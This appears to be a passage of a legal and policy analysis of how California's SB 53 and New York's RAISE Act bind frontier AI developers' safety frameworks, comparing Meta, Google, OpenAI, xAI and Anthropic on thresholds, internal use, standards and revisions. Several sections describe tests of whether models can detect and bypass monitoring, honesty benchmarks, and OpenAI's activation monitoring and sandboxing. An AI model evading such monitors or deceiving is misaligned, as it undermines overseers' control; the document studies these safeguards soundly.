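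The age of the two documents is a bigger problem. The version Meta had online in January dated from February 2025 and referred to voluntary commitments Meta had signed in May 2024. According to the change log in version 2, the April rewrite added loss of control as a risk, incident response provisions, and reports on internal use. SB 53 requires a framework to cover incident response and internal use. If Meta was already a large frontier developer and had no other framework, it was probably missing required material for the first three months of the year. Google's case is less clear. The GovAI reviewer lists a governance section among version 3.1's additions, but version 3.0 could have covered governance elsewhere.

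### Why a second document matters

SB 53 requires a large developer to comply with its frontier AI framework, but not with its other safety policies. For example, a company could promise in a voluntary policy that outside experts will review every report on a model's risks, but write in its statutory framework only that it may consult experts. If it then skipped a review, it would still be complying with the framework.

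The attorney general could argue that the voluntary policy is also a frontier AI framework, since a serious policy of this kind fits the act's definition. The company would reply that the act requires "a frontier AI framework" and that the company has identified which document is its framework. This reply is fairly strong if that document covers all ten required subjects by itself.

OpenAI would be in a weaker position because its statutory framework refers readers to an appendix of the Preparedness Framework for more detail on how the company governs deployment. Governance is one of the ten subjects, so the state could argue that OpenAI made that appendix part of its statutory framework.

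OpenAI also wrote that the two documents "together describe OpenAI's practices". If OpenAI was not following the Preparedness Framework, that statement could violate the misstatement clause, unless the statement was reasonable and made in good faith.

In its December announcement, Anthropic argued that SB 53 ensures that companies' safety commitments "can't be abandoned quietly later". This is true of commitments in Anthropic's Frontier Compliance Framework, since the act requires a published justification for any material change. But the act would not clearly require Anthropic to explain why it dropped a promise that appeared only in its Responsible Scaling Policy, where it sets out what it considers best practice.

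A company can reasonably keep a voluntary policy separate. It may set a more ambitious goal if missing that goal would not be a legal violation, and it can test new methods without first asking its lawyers whether it can keep using them. OpenAI gives a similar reason, writing that it intends the Preparedness Framework partly to advance the science of managing severe risks.

The GovAI reviewer thought separate documents were unnecessary and tentatively welcomed Google's use of a single framework. A single framework is easier for the public, because a reader of Anthropic's or OpenAI's policies has to check which document contains a promise before knowing whether the state can clearly enforce it.

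### Commitments, practices and discretion

How firmly a promise binds a company depends on its wording as well as its location. If a company writes that it "will" run a test, skipping the test violates the framework. A description of current practice, such as "we review", probably binds the company too, because it must comply with the whole document and stopping the practice would make the description false.

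The word "may" leaves the decision to the company. For example, xAI wrote that it "may" temporarily shut down a system if it determines that leaving the system running would "materially and unjustifiably increase the likelihood of a catastrophic event". Leaving the system running would not violate that provision.

The table compares four documents on four of the subjects the act requires them to cover. Only xAI's text dates from before the duty began. The Google column is based on GovAI's review of version 3.1.

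| Subject | OpenAI, Frontier Governance Framework | Google, version 3.1, April 2026 | Meta, version 2, April 2026 | xAI, December 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thresholds | **Commitment:** a model "is not deployed" while its remaining risk is too high | **Practice:** certain capability levels trigger assessment and mitigation | **Commitment:** deployment "will not be implemented" until harder hacking tests are complete | **Commitment:** the model answers fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions. **Discretion:** benefits "may outweigh the risks" |
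| Internal use | **Discretion:** the framework covers internal models "in some cases" | **Practice:** one capability level concerns models that could undermine human control | **Commitment:** Meta "will also regularly assess" the risk. **Discretion:** it sends authorities a summary "as appropriate" | **Practice:** xAI reviews "oversight evasion before extensive rollout" |
| Outside assessment | **Discretion:** OpenAI "may solicit and obtain input from external experts" | **Discretion:** Google may involve external parties "as needed" | **Discretion:** Meta uses experts "when appropriate". **Commitment:** it will publish how much access they had | **Discretion:** xAI "may" give vetted testers unredacted documents |
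| Governance | **Practice:** a Safety Advisory Group gives advice on deployment | **Practice:** Google divides responsibility across the company and has escalation procedures | **Commitment:** one of two senior officers "will determine" whether to approve a model | **Practice:** "risk owners" carry out periodic audits |

Anthropic's announcement is less detailed than these four texts. It describes a tiered system for evaluating capabilities and lists sabotage by AI and loss of control among the risks the framework covers. It does not discuss outside assessment or governance.

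### Thresholds for dangerous capabilities

Meta's thresholds for hacking are the easiest to follow. Meta first gives a model simple challenges, such as breaking into a single vulnerable machine, and allows ten attempts at each. If the model succeeds less than 75% of the time in every category of challenge, Meta rates the model's risk as "moderate or lower" and needs no further hacking tests to set the rating.

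If the model reaches 75% in any category, Meta provisionally rates it "high" and does not deploy it before running more realistic tests. The high rating becomes final if, for example, the model breaks into a simulated corporate network from start to finish without setting off standard alarms. Meta may then deploy the model only after showing that safeguards have reduced the risk to moderate or lower. Meta would clearly break its framework if it released a model that scored 80% in one category before running the realistic tests.

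Meta is less definite about biology, giving its thresholds only as an "illustrative example". In that example, a model must refuse or safely answer at least 80% of the questions in a test on information relevant to biological weapons, and at least 40% when the test includes typical attempts to get around its safeguards. xAI's limit of 1 in 20 implies that its models should decline more than 95% of restricted questions. The companies use different questions, so xAI's higher percentage doesn't necessarily mean its rule is stricter.

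Both companies also use MASK, the test of whether a model lies under pressure. xAI requires a dishonesty rate below 50% before any deployment. Meta gives a score of at least 40% as an example threshold and applies it only to models that have reached certain capabilities, such as completing software tasks that would take a professional two hours or more. If Meta's figure is an honesty score, a model could fail to be honest in up to 60% of cases and still pass.

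xAI's numbers are firm until the section on deployment decisions. There the company wrote that the expected benefits of a release may outweigh the risks that a particular benchmark identifies. It gave the example of releasing a model with dangerous hacking abilities to trusted parties because it would help defenders more than attackers. This may be sensible for such a release, but xAI did not limit the exception to hacking or to trusted users. If its model answered 1 in 10 restricted biology questions, it could cite this passage to defend releasing it anyway. The state could reply that the passage does not override a specific condition for deployment.

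OpenAI describes its thresholds in words, with three tiers each for hacking, weapons and loss of control. A model reaches the second tier for weapons if it gives a novice with a basic technical background enough help to create a known biological or chemical threat. OpenAI measures that help against what the novice could have done with the tools available in 2021. Fixing the date is a useful precaution. If OpenAI instead used the tools available at each model's release, models already on the market would keep raising the baseline, and a dangerous new model might seem to add little.

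But OpenAI decides whether a model has reached a tier by making "a holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence", and no test score settles the question. It promises "appropriate" safeguards without specifying which ones each tier requires. It also says it will not deploy a model whose remaining risk exceeds acceptable levels. To prove that OpenAI broke this rule, the state would have to show that the company itself had found the risk unacceptable, or that its judgment did not follow the process in its framework.

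Google uses "critical capability levels", at which a model could pose a heightened risk of severe harm without further safeguards. In version 3.1 it added lower levels for harm that is "significant" but not severe. The GovAI reviewer praised these for starting precautions earlier, but found that the two levels for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons differ only in the words "significant" and "severe". Without an explanation of the difference, outsiders can't tell which level a model has reached.

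### Internal use and evading oversight

Meta comes closest to explaining how it would detect a model that gets around oversight. Its first test gives a model an ordinary task and a second task with a conflicting goal. The model reaches the checkpoint if it consistently completes both tasks and does nearly as well as it would with only one. Meta then repeats the test with monitoring systems in place and checks whether the model can identify and bypass them without being caught.

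These tests measure only whether a model could evade supervision, so Meta also evaluates whether it tends to deceive. A model might be able to disable a monitor but never try to. Both kinds of evidence are useful for assessing internal models, which may have access to the company's code and computers.

Meta is less firm about reporting to the state. It wrote that it will provide "relevant authorities" with summaries of its internal-use assessments "as appropriate", but SB 53 requires companies to send the state these summaries regularly. Meta's wording doesn't reduce that duty, though it could confuse employees who treat the framework as their instructions.

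OpenAI's framework covers internal use more narrowly than the act does. The company wrote that its processes apply to models it has deployed externally, "and in some cases internally" with respect to the risk of circumventing oversight. The act requires developers to address catastrophic risk from internal use in general, and gives circumvention as one example. If an employee used an unreleased model to plan an attack on a power grid, the model would not have evaded oversight, so on a literal reading OpenAI's sentence would not cover the risk.

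Other parts of OpenAI's framework partly fill this gap. OpenAI may approve a model for internal use if the remaining risk is acceptable, and the framework describes security measures against insiders. One measure is that "Model execution is sandboxed, with restricted egress by default," which means OpenAI normally runs models in isolated environments with limited outside connections. This practice is specific enough for investigators to check.

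xAI gave internal risk reviews only one sentence, which does not explain what a review involves or what would stop a rollout. The sentence may be enough for California, but it would be much harder to defend under New York's requirement for detail. xAI replaced the document in June 2026, six months before New York's duty begins.

Google's new level for stealth and situational awareness applies when the company cannot rule out that a model's capabilities significantly undermine human control. The GovAI reviewer called this definition "notably vague" and wanted to know which evaluations Google would use. One advantage of the wording is that uncertainty about human control counts as a reason to take precautions. But without specified tests, Google decides how much uncertainty is needed for the level to apply.

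### Outside assessors and the people in charge

None of the four documents in the table clearly requires the company to have outsiders test every frontier model. OpenAI writes that it "may" use independent evaluators, tests of its safeguards, and expert opinions for its Safety Advisory Group, so it could release a model without using any of them and still comply with that part of its framework.

xAI named SecureBio, NIST, RAND and EBRC as the organizations whose experts had helped with its biological and chemical safeguards, but it did not commit to having them test future models.

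Meta's commitment to disclosure is more useful. Meta promises that the preparedness reports it publishes when it releases models will describe the time and resources spent on evaluations and the access it gave to internal and external evaluators. Meta could still decide that outside testing was not appropriate, but readers would see how much access outsiders had received.

Anthropic has made a firmer commitment on outside review. The GovAI reviewer, who wanted Google to make similar commitments, notes that Anthropic has said it will seek external review of its Risk Reports under certain conditions. But Risk Reports are part of the Responsible Scaling Policy, which Anthropic describes as voluntary. California would struggle to enforce this commitment through the adherence clause unless the Frontier Compliance Framework also contains it.

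Meta is also the clearest about who makes decisions. Its Chief AI Officer and Director of Alignment and Risk assign each model a pre-safeguard risk rating. Either officer may then ask for more tests, require more safeguards or approve deployment, although another passage of the framework says deployment requires the Chief AI Officer's approval.

xAI's risk owners have responsibility for audits and for watching for incidents, but the company did not identify their positions or give them an express power to stop a release. OpenAI names the company within its corporate group that is responsible for complying with SB 53 and the board committee that receives material changes to the framework.

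The GovAI reviewer found Google's governance section thin because it does not specify who can block a deployment or what happens when internal teams disagree. Google (2026) answered part of this in an account of its responsible AI work, where it wrote that Google DeepMind's Launch Review forum approves model releases. It also described a council that includes members of senior management and of the board of its parent company, Alphabet. The misstatement clause could apply to these statements if they were false and concerned catastrophic risk. But the adherence clause would not clearly require Google to keep the forum, because Google described the forum outside its framework.

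### Independent reviews

No outside body appears to have published a systematic audit of companies' compliance with SB 53 in 2026. The closest substitutes are a broad safety index and reviews of individual documents.

The Future of Life Institute's July 2026 index assessed AI companies' safety practices in general. It found that all five companies had published and updated fuller frameworks as American and European deadlines approached, which suggests that the new laws encouraged them to write more down. It also found that the frameworks had "weak teeth", partly because they sometimes lacked genuinely independent audits. It credited Anthropic with a comparatively detailed framework and commitments to third-party audits. The index does not separate statutory duties from voluntary commitments, so its ratings do not show whether a company obeyed SB 53.

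The GovAI review uses a narrower method: it compares version 3.1 of Google's framework with earlier versions and with other companies' policies, then lists strengths and weaknesses without giving a score. It is one team member's opinion, not GovAI's official position. The review is good evidence of what Google promised, but it did not examine whether Google's staff kept those promises.

Auditing compliance would require internal evidence. To check Meta's hacking threshold, for example, an auditor would compare the dates of the realistic tests and of deployment, and examine the original scores. To check xAI's audits, the auditor would need the risk owners' records. SB 53 does not give the public access to this evidence. Americans for Responsible Innovation objects that the act provides no systematic way to verify compliance, and that enforcement therefore depends on press reports, whistleblowers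 and the attorney general's suspicions.

Outsiders can at least use Meta's report on a new model to check whether the company disclosed its evaluators' access as promised, or whether its reported refusal rates met its own example of an acceptable result. xAI wrote in its framework only that it "may" share benchmark results with "relevant audiences" after major releases, so it has not committed there to publishing the scores that would show whether it kept to its limits. The act separately requires a summary of the results of its risk assessments.

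## How standards enter the frameworks

Element 1 of both acts concerns outside standards. A large developer in California must describe how it approaches "incorporating national standards, international standards, and industry-consensus best practices" into its framework. New York's list is the same, but developers there must describe in detail how they handle incorporating these standards and practices.

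Neither act names a standard, defines these terms or requires a company to adopt any particular document, though some summaries suggest otherwise. Wharton's *Developments in Accountable AI* lists "alignment with recognized standards" among a framework's required contents and gives two examples, but element 1 contains neither the examples nor the word "alignment". Steptoe's *California Is Instituting New Compliance Obligations Under the First AI Safety Act* tells developers to make their frameworks comply with global standards or report publicly how they fall short. SB 53 contains no such reporting duty, so a company can borrow from one standard and ignore the rest without explaining why.

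New York also left out the sentence in which the California Legislature encouraged developers to follow industry best practices in their transparency reports.

### The documents a developer could cite

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US federal agency, published its voluntary AI Risk Management Framework in January 2023. The framework has four parts, called govern, map, measure and manage. A company that follows it makes people responsible for risk, works out where a system could cause harm, tests for that harm and decides how to respond. NIST mostly lets the framework's users decide how much risk is acceptable, but it advises that if a system presents unacceptable risks, including catastrophic ones, developers should safely stop development and deployment until they can manage those risks. A companion profile from July 2024 applies the four parts to generative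 AI and covers the risk that it could help people with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard from 2023, sets requirements for an AI management system, which is the set of policies, risk assessments, internal audits and management reviews an organization uses to control its work on AI. Outside auditors can certify that a company meets it. ISO/IEC 23894 gives guidance on managing AI risk and is not meant for certification.

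Neither ISO document sets a limit on how dangerous a model may be. A company could pass an audit under ISO/IEC 42001 while selling a model that can guide a novice through making a pathogen, if the company had assessed that risk and dealt with it according to its own criteria.

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in 2023 to share safety practices. Its publications are closer to the subject of the two acts. METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, includes a Forum brief on the components of a frontier safety framework in its index, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*. Such a brief is a natural candidate for an "industry-consensus" practice, although the acts do not specify how many companies must agree to form a consensus.

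### New work in 2025 and 2026

NIST addressed frontier AI more directly in January 2025, when it published a second draft of guidelines on the misuse of powerful foundation models. The European Union published its Code of Practice in July. METR (2025) wrote a sample framework for an imaginary developer and released it for anyone to copy. The sample is based mainly on the Code's chapter on safety and security.

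The Code may not be an "international standard", since it exists to help companies comply with one jurisdiction's law. A developer can safely treat it as one, because element 1 allows a company to describe more sources than it has to.

In the United States, activity in mid-2026 was mostly political. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) reports that the White House issued an executive order on advanced AI on 1 June and that OpenAI published a proposal for federal regulation the next day. OpenAI wanted Congress to write recent state laws, including SB 53 and the RAISE Act, into federal law and then override the states. It also wanted a stronger Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the part of NIST that tests advanced models. Two members of Congress, Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, had their own draft bill that week.

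A developer cannot incorporate a proposal or a draft bill into its framework as a standard. But if the center issued a standard for testing frontier models, element 1 would cover it without any change to either act.

### What the companies cite

OpenAI uses wording of three different strengths when it cites standards. It says its approach to frontier risks is "informed by" standards including ISO 42001 and the NIST framework, and also draws on METR's proposal for responsible scaling policies. Its information security program is "aligned with" ISO 27001, the main international standard for information security, and three related standards on cloud security and privacy. It also lists "ISO 27001 certification" among the ways it checks its security controls.

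OpenAI therefore uses its firmest wording for ordinary information security and its weakest for the standards that bear on whether a model is too dangerous to release. The information security program still matters for catastrophic risk, because it also protects model weights from theft.

In December 2025, xAI wrote that it "references" the NIST framework, ISO/IEC 42001 and best practices from the Frontier Model Forum, such as protocols for red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. By June 2026, it had dropped the Forum from that sentence and kept the other two. Referencing a standard only means mentioning it, so the sentence is true as soon as xAI publishes it. In the next sentence, xAI writes that it evaluates these standards during annual reviews and integrates them into its benchmarks and safeguards. That statement is more useful because the state could point to a specific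 broken promise if a year passed without such an evaluation.

In the June text, xAI chose its four risk categories by following the EU Code's safety and security chapter. One of them, harmful manipulation, was not a category in the December version. The Code seems to have influenced the June text's content more than NIST or ISO did.

Google and Meta are vaguer. Google DeepMind describes its framework as "informed by the broader conversation" about such frameworks. According to ConductAtlas' *Google DeepMind Frontier Safety Framework*, the company also considers it vital to speed up work on common industry standards, which suggests that it finds the existing ones inadequate. Meta's sections on scope, governance and transparency refer to "industry best practices" without identifying the practices or their source. For example, Meta may publish an extra report on a model when those practices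 call for one. Either company's phrase alone would be hard to defend as a detailed description under New York's act.

Anthropic, for example, announced in January 2025 that it had achieved accredited certification under ISO/IEC 42001 (Anthropic 2025). Its *Voluntary Commitments* presents such certificates as "independent validation of our risk frameworks". That description is fair if it means that auditors found a working system for managing risk, but the certificate is not evidence that they checked whether Anthropic's capability thresholds were in the right place, because the standard does not set any.

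### When departing from a standard breaks the law

Davis Polk reads SB 53 as requiring developers to comply with "any practices described in their published framework". If citing a standard such as ISO/IEC 42001 made all of its practices binding, a developer could take on dozens of legal duties that its framework never mentions.

New York's rules on incident reporting suggest that citing a standard in a framework does not turn that standard into law. Section 1422, as the New York State Senate printed it, expressly makes it a violation of the act for a developer who chooses to follow a designated federal guidance document, instead of the state's reporting rule, to fail to meet the document's standards. Element 1 has no such sentence, although the legislators knew how to write one.

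The state could reply that they didn't need to, because a developer must comply with its whole framework, including any promise in it to follow a standard. That is true, but the duty to follow a standard then depends on what the developer has promised. Contract law offers a rough comparison. Courts generally treat an outside document as part of a contract only if the contract refers to it clearly and shows that the parties meant to be bound by it.

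Suppose a company cites ISO/IEC 42001, which requires internal audits at planned intervals, and then cancels those audits for two years. Whether it has violated the adherence clause depends on the wording.

A company that writes "Our framework is informed by ISO/IEC 42001" does not violate its framework by rejecting parts of that standard, because the sentence only tells readers where some of the company's ideas came from. The sentence would be false only if the standard had played no real part in writing the framework, and that would raise a problem under the misstatement clause.

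**"Our risk management aligns with ISO/IEC 42001."** The state has a good case against a company that says this and then runs no internal audits for two years. Internal audits are how management finds out whether the rest of the system is working, so a company without them is no longer doing what it described. The company would answer that aligning with a standard means agreeing with it in general, and that a company wanting to promise full conformity would get a certificate. OpenAI could make this argument with some force, since it uses "aligned with" for four security standards but mentions certification for only one. The argument would probably succeed if an audit were three weeks late, but it is much weaker if the company has stopped auditing altogether.

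If a framework says the company "aligns with" a standard, a departure from that standard is therefore a violation only if it is serious enough that the statement no longer fairly describes what the company does. No court has decided how serious the departure must be under either act, and California's instruction to construe its act liberally might favor the state.

**"Our management system is certified to ISO/IEC 42001."** The company has promised that it holds a certificate, which is easier to check than alignment with a standard. These certificates usually last three years, with yearly checks by the auditor. If the auditor withdrew the certificate over the missing audits and the company left the sentence in its framework, both the adherence clause and the misstatement clause could apply. But auditors often let a company correct a smaller lapse and keep its certificate, so the company could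 depart from the standard for a time without breaking this promise.

Anthropic announced its ISO/IEC 42001 certificate outside its framework, so if the company let the certificate lapse, the announcement alone would not give California a claim under the adherence clause.

The choice of standard matters as well as the verb. Companies can adapt the NIST framework to their own needs, so it is difficult to show that one has stopped aligning with it. A company that skipped one test, for example, would still be measuring risk. But suppose a company wrote "we align with the NIST AI Risk Management Framework", found that its new model posed a catastrophic risk it could not yet manage, and released it anyway. The state could cite NIST's advice to stop in that situation. The company would reply that this is advice in a voluntary document, and the state could not be confident of winning. New York dropped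 its ban on dangerous releases, but a company that commits to aligning with NIST could bring back a weak version of the ban for itself, perhaps without noticing.

Companies should also specify which edition of a standard they mean. xAI says it based its security standards on the third revision of NIST 800-171, a set of requirements for protecting sensitive government information outside federal systems. If NIST issued a fourth revision with stricter controls, xAI's statement would still refer only to the third. OpenAI gives no edition for ISO 27001, so if that standard were revised, it would be unclear whether the company had promised to follow the new edition.

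New York's act should make vague citations less common, because a company describing in detail how it handles a standard would probably have to identify the parts it uses. It might write that it follows ISO/IEC 42001 on internal audits, conducts one every six months and does not apply the standard's other controls to research models. The state would then not have to argue about what "aligns" means, because a missed audit would violate the text of the framework.

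### The case for leaving standards open

The existing standards are a poor fit for frontier models. *Safety Frameworks and Standards* (2025), from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, notes that AI risk management standards predate the era of general-purpose AI, and that their publishers update them less regularly than companies update their safety frameworks. If California had made ISO/IEC 42001 compulsory in 2025, developers would have had to spend time documenting a management system that gives little guidance on whether a model can evade its monitors. Switching to a better standard would then have taken another bill.

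Anthropic makes a similar argument about federal law, calling for flexible, lightweight requirements that "can adapt as consensus best practices emerge". It has an obvious commercial interest in lighter requirements, but its point about timing is sound. xAI replaced its framework within six months, and legislatures rarely move that fast.

The Oxford researchers point out that risk management standards in aviation and medical devices offer well-tested terms and practices. They also welcome a move toward harmonization, which company frameworks lack. If one company's "high" risk is another's "moderate", customers and officials cannot easily compare the companies' promises.

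The main objection to leaving the choice open is that the companies help write the consensus they cite. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Identification* (2025), Anthropic relies partly on conversations with other companies at the Frontier Model Forum to decide which catastrophic risks to prioritize. OpenAI also takes feedback from the Forum when it identifies risks, and both companies helped found it. Suppose the members agreed that two days of outside testing was enough for a new model, and the Forum published this as a best practice. Each member could then cite it under element 1 as an industry consensus, although nobody outside the industry had approved it.

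Companies do not control the whole process. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes the emerging consensus on frontier AI as a "complex coevolution between governments and companies". OpenAI says it also considers feedback from academics, the US government and the European Commission. The objection applies less to NIST, a government agency, and to ISO, where national standards bodies vote on the final text. It applies most to the Forum's documents, which are also the most specific to frontier models.

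Neither act excuses a developer for breaking its own framework on the grounds that its competitors do the same, so citing a weak consensus gives a company little legal protection. The damage comes earlier, when the company writes the framework, because it can set a low standard and present it to the public as the industry's judgment.

The standards are immature, which is a good reason not to write one into a statute but doesn't justify leaving the choice entirely to developers. New York's procedure for incident reporting avoids both problems, because the office can designate a document by regulation and must revoke the designation if the document no longer meets the act's conditions. The legislature could extend that procedure to testing or security once suitable standards exist. In the meantime, the office could try to use its rulemaking power to make each developer publish which standards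 it follows, in which edition, and where it departs from them. Steptoe mistakenly read a duty close to this one into California's act.

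## Revising a framework: Anthropic and OpenAI in 2026

A company can remove a promise from its framework if it no longer wants to keep it. California and New York have the same rules for revising a framework. A large developer must review its framework at least once a year and update it "as appropriate". If it makes a material modification, it must clearly and conspicuously publish the new text and a justification for the change within 30 days.

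In February 2026, Anthropic revised its Responsible Scaling Policy to remove a pledge to pause, and in August, OpenAI announced that it would revise its Preparedness Framework. These are the companies' best-known safety policies. Neither is the document that its company now designates for SB 53, but both are useful test cases for the rules.

### Annual review and the 30-day rule

A company must review its framework every year, but it can leave the framework unchanged if it finds nothing to fix. Carnegie Endowment (2025) overstated this duty when it said that companies must update their frameworks at least once a year. A company does not have to publish anything about the review, so outsiders cannot tell whether an unchanged framework was reviewed carefully or not at all.

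"Once per year" could mean once in each calendar year or once every twelve months. If it means each calendar year, a company could review its framework in January 2026 and not again until December 2027.

The 30-day rule covers material changes that strengthen a framework as well as those that weaken it, so a company must also justify a major new safeguard. But neither act requires a developer to get the state's approval for a change, give notice before making it, or keep the new framework as strict as the old one. A company could replace six weeks of outside testing with two days of testing by its own staff, as long as the new text still covered the ten required subjects and described protocols for managing catastrophic risk.

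The acts also set no standard for the justification. "Our competitors do not do this" would be a poor reason, but probably a sufficient one if true. The misstatement clause does require some honesty. A company that claimed it had dropped a test because the results were unreliable, when it had wanted to save money, would be misleading the public about how it manages catastrophic risk.

There is a reasonable case for giving companies this much freedom. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) describes an "evidence dilemma", in which acting too early may entrench ineffective policies and waiting may leave society exposed to serious risks. SB 53 is meant to ease the dilemma by letting companies design their own practices and disclose the evidence behind them. A developer that needed permission for every change might keep running a test that no longer suited its models. But this argument depends on companies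 explaining what went wrong with the old rule, because officials otherwise learn little from a revision.

### Anthropic drops its pledge to pause

In its original policy of September 2023, Anthropic made if-then commitments that tied higher capability levels to stricter sets of safeguards, called AI Safety Levels (ASLs). Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, explain that Anthropic also committed to pausing development and deployment if it could not put the required safeguards in place before reaching the next level. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, omits that commitment.

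Anthropic kept the safeguards it was already using, including the ASL-3 protections against chemical and biological misuse. But it moved a stronger security standard, designed to stop governments from stealing model weights, from its own commitments to its recommendations for the whole industry. It also added a Frontier Safety Roadmap, which sets goals that the company describes as public but not binding, and a Risk Report, published every three to six months, which assesses the overall risk from its models.

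Anthropic (2026) published its reasons on the same day. It had found its capability thresholds much more ambiguous than expected. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low. But the tests did not show that the risk was high either. A longer laboratory trial also gave ambiguous results, and such studies took so long that more powerful models were available by the end. Anthropic's other reasons were an anti-regulatory political climate and the difficulty of meeting the highest requirements alone. It cited RAND, which had called the top standard in its own report on protecting model weights "currently not possible".

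Anthropic's announcement explains the new structure at length but never uses the word "pause". Anthropic argued elsewhere that if responsible developers paused while less careful ones went ahead, the result could be "a world that is less safe", according to *Anthropic ditches its core safety promise* (Duffy and Eadicicco, 2026). Williams and Freund report that, in the policy itself, Anthropic claimed it would lose the ability to do safety research if it fell behind.

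Duffy and Eadicicco presented the change as a company founded on safety concerns giving way to competition. They noted that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had given Anthropic an ultimatum that week to loosen its safeguards or risk losing a $200 million contract, but they found no clear link between the two events. City AM's *Anthropic ditches AI safety policy to keep up with OpenAI* called the change the possible start of a "scary slippery slope". An Anthropic spokesperson replied that the company had said from the beginning that it would need to revise the policy rapidly.

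Williams and Freund at first viewed the update negatively, mainly because they thought it made Anthropic more likely to release models with unacceptable risks. They also worried that other companies would use it as an excuse to weaken their own policies. They became more positive after looking more closely. The old pledge was weaker than many people believed, because a footnote let Anthropic lower its safeguards if competitors were not using equivalent ones. The old policy also gave the company a reason not to declare that a model had reached a threshold, since doing so would trigger expensive safeguards or even a pause. They concluded that openly dropping the pledge was better than keeping it and using the escape clause in the footnote.

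That is a good argument for candor but a weaker defense of the timing. Anthropic wrote that it was restructuring the policy before it reached the higher levels. If a company can withdraw an if-then commitment once it sees how hard it would be to keep, the main deterrent is bad publicity.

### Whether Anthropic's statutory framework changed

When Anthropic announced version 3.0 of its voluntary policy, it did not mention any change to the Frontier Compliance Framework, its document for SB 53, so it is unclear whether the company revised both. If the pledge to pause was never in the Frontier Compliance Framework, dropping it from the voluntary policy did not trigger the 30-day rule. If Anthropic removed the pledge from both documents on 24 February, it had until 26 March to publish the new framework and justify the change.

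Williams and Freund found that Anthropic had removed radiological risks, nuclear risks and references to cyber operations from the voluntary policy. When Anthropic introduced the Frontier Compliance Framework in December, it listed all three among the risks covered. If that list still stands, the statutory framework now appears broader than the voluntary policy on these subjects. Anthropic could not safely have removed these risks from the statutory framework, because the act's definition of catastrophic risk includes radiological and nuclear weapons and unsupervised cyberattacks.

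Version 3.0 also helps illustrate what counts as a "material" change, a term neither act defines. In securities law, courts ask whether a reasonable investor would probably consider a fact important. A similar test here would be whether a change would matter to a reasonable person relying on the framework, such as a customer or a state official. If the Responsible Scaling Policy had been Anthropic's statutory framework, dropping the pledge to pause would clearly have been a material change, unlike correcting a job title.

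Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy also redefined a threshold. The old threshold was a model that could fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher at Anthropic. If a model reached it, the company would have had to write an "affirmative case" explaining how it had reduced the risks to acceptable levels. The new threshold is a model that could compress two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one, and Anthropic no longer promises an affirmative case even then. A model could therefore replace junior researchers without reaching the new threshold, so this change would probably have been material too.

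On the same assumption, Anthropic would have met the 30-day deadline, since it published the new policy and its reasons together. But its justification might have been incomplete. The acts require a justification "for that modification", which suggests that a company has to explain each material change, not just the revision as a whole. Williams and Freund found no explanation in the new policy for removing radiological and nuclear risks.

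Where a company puts its explanation could also matter. In May 2025, before SB 53 became law, Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reported that Anthropic might have abandoned an early commitment about ASL-4. The company's version history page did not explicitly highlight the change, but a marked-up PDF linked from the page discussed it. A company that handled a change to its statutory framework this way would have trouble showing that it had published the justification "clearly and conspicuously".

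### OpenAI promises a new Preparedness Framework

On 18 August, OpenAI wrote in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that "We will evolve our Preparedness Framework." Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, described this as a rewrite and reported that OpenAI thought the document, most of which dates to December 2023, no longer fit the systems it was building.

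As of late November 2026, OpenAI does not appear to have published the revised text or a date for its release. The latest known version is OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), version 2, dated 15 April 2025. OpenAI has therefore given its reasons for starting the revision, but no final justification that can be assessed.

OpenAI cited the attack on Hugging Face in July and preliminary evidence that its upcoming model Astra might reach the "Critical" level for hacking. According to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), models were approaching or reaching thresholds that had been only hypothetical in the framework. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) says that OpenAI also told reporters its new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically", though the incident had shown how urgent they were.

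By then OpenAI had changed some of its practices. It wrote that it now required monitoring whenever models of a certain capability had access to tools during reinforcement learning or evaluation. Detectors check a model's internal activity at every token and pass possible problems to automated investigators. After a top-priority alert, OpenAI expects staff to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert was false. OpenAI estimated that the monitoring added about 20% to the computing cost of the work it covered. From 7 August, OpenAI also monitored all use of Astra with tools.

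It is unclear whether a company that changes its practices in this way has modified its framework. The acts define a framework as "documented technical and organizational protocols" for catastrophic risk, not as a particular web page. If OpenAI wrote the new monitoring rules into its internal procedures, the state could argue that the company had materially changed those protocols. On that argument, OpenAI would have had to publish the change to its Astra monitoring by 6 September. The August post described the change in detail, but it was not a modified framework.

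OpenAI could reasonably answer that its statutory document, the Frontier Governance Framework, promises "appropriate" safeguards, and that stronger monitoring is a way of keeping that promise, not a new one. But a company that weakened its monitoring could give the same answer. A vaguer framework therefore lets a company change more of its practices without making a material modification.

Revising the Preparedness Framework could also affect the statutory document, which relies on an appendix to the Preparedness Framework for details of governance. On 28 May, OpenAI (2026) promised to update the statutory document as its approach evolved. But if OpenAI rewrote that appendix to let one executive approve releases alone, it might materially change its statutory framework without editing the statutory document itself. It would be safer to treat the change as material and publish a justification.

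In April 2025, OpenAI released version 2 of its framework together with a post, *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), which described a sharper focus on specific risks and stronger requirements for minimizing them. Anthropic also published its reasons for version 3.0 on the day of release. These examples suggest that large developers could usually meet a deadline much shorter than 30 days.

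OpenAI must follow its current framework until it publishes a revised one, even if it is planning the revision. In September, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of failing to publish risk assessments it had committed to publishing, including assessments of loss of control (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases*). Whether or not the accusation is correct, OpenAI could not defend itself by citing a revised framework it had not finished writing.

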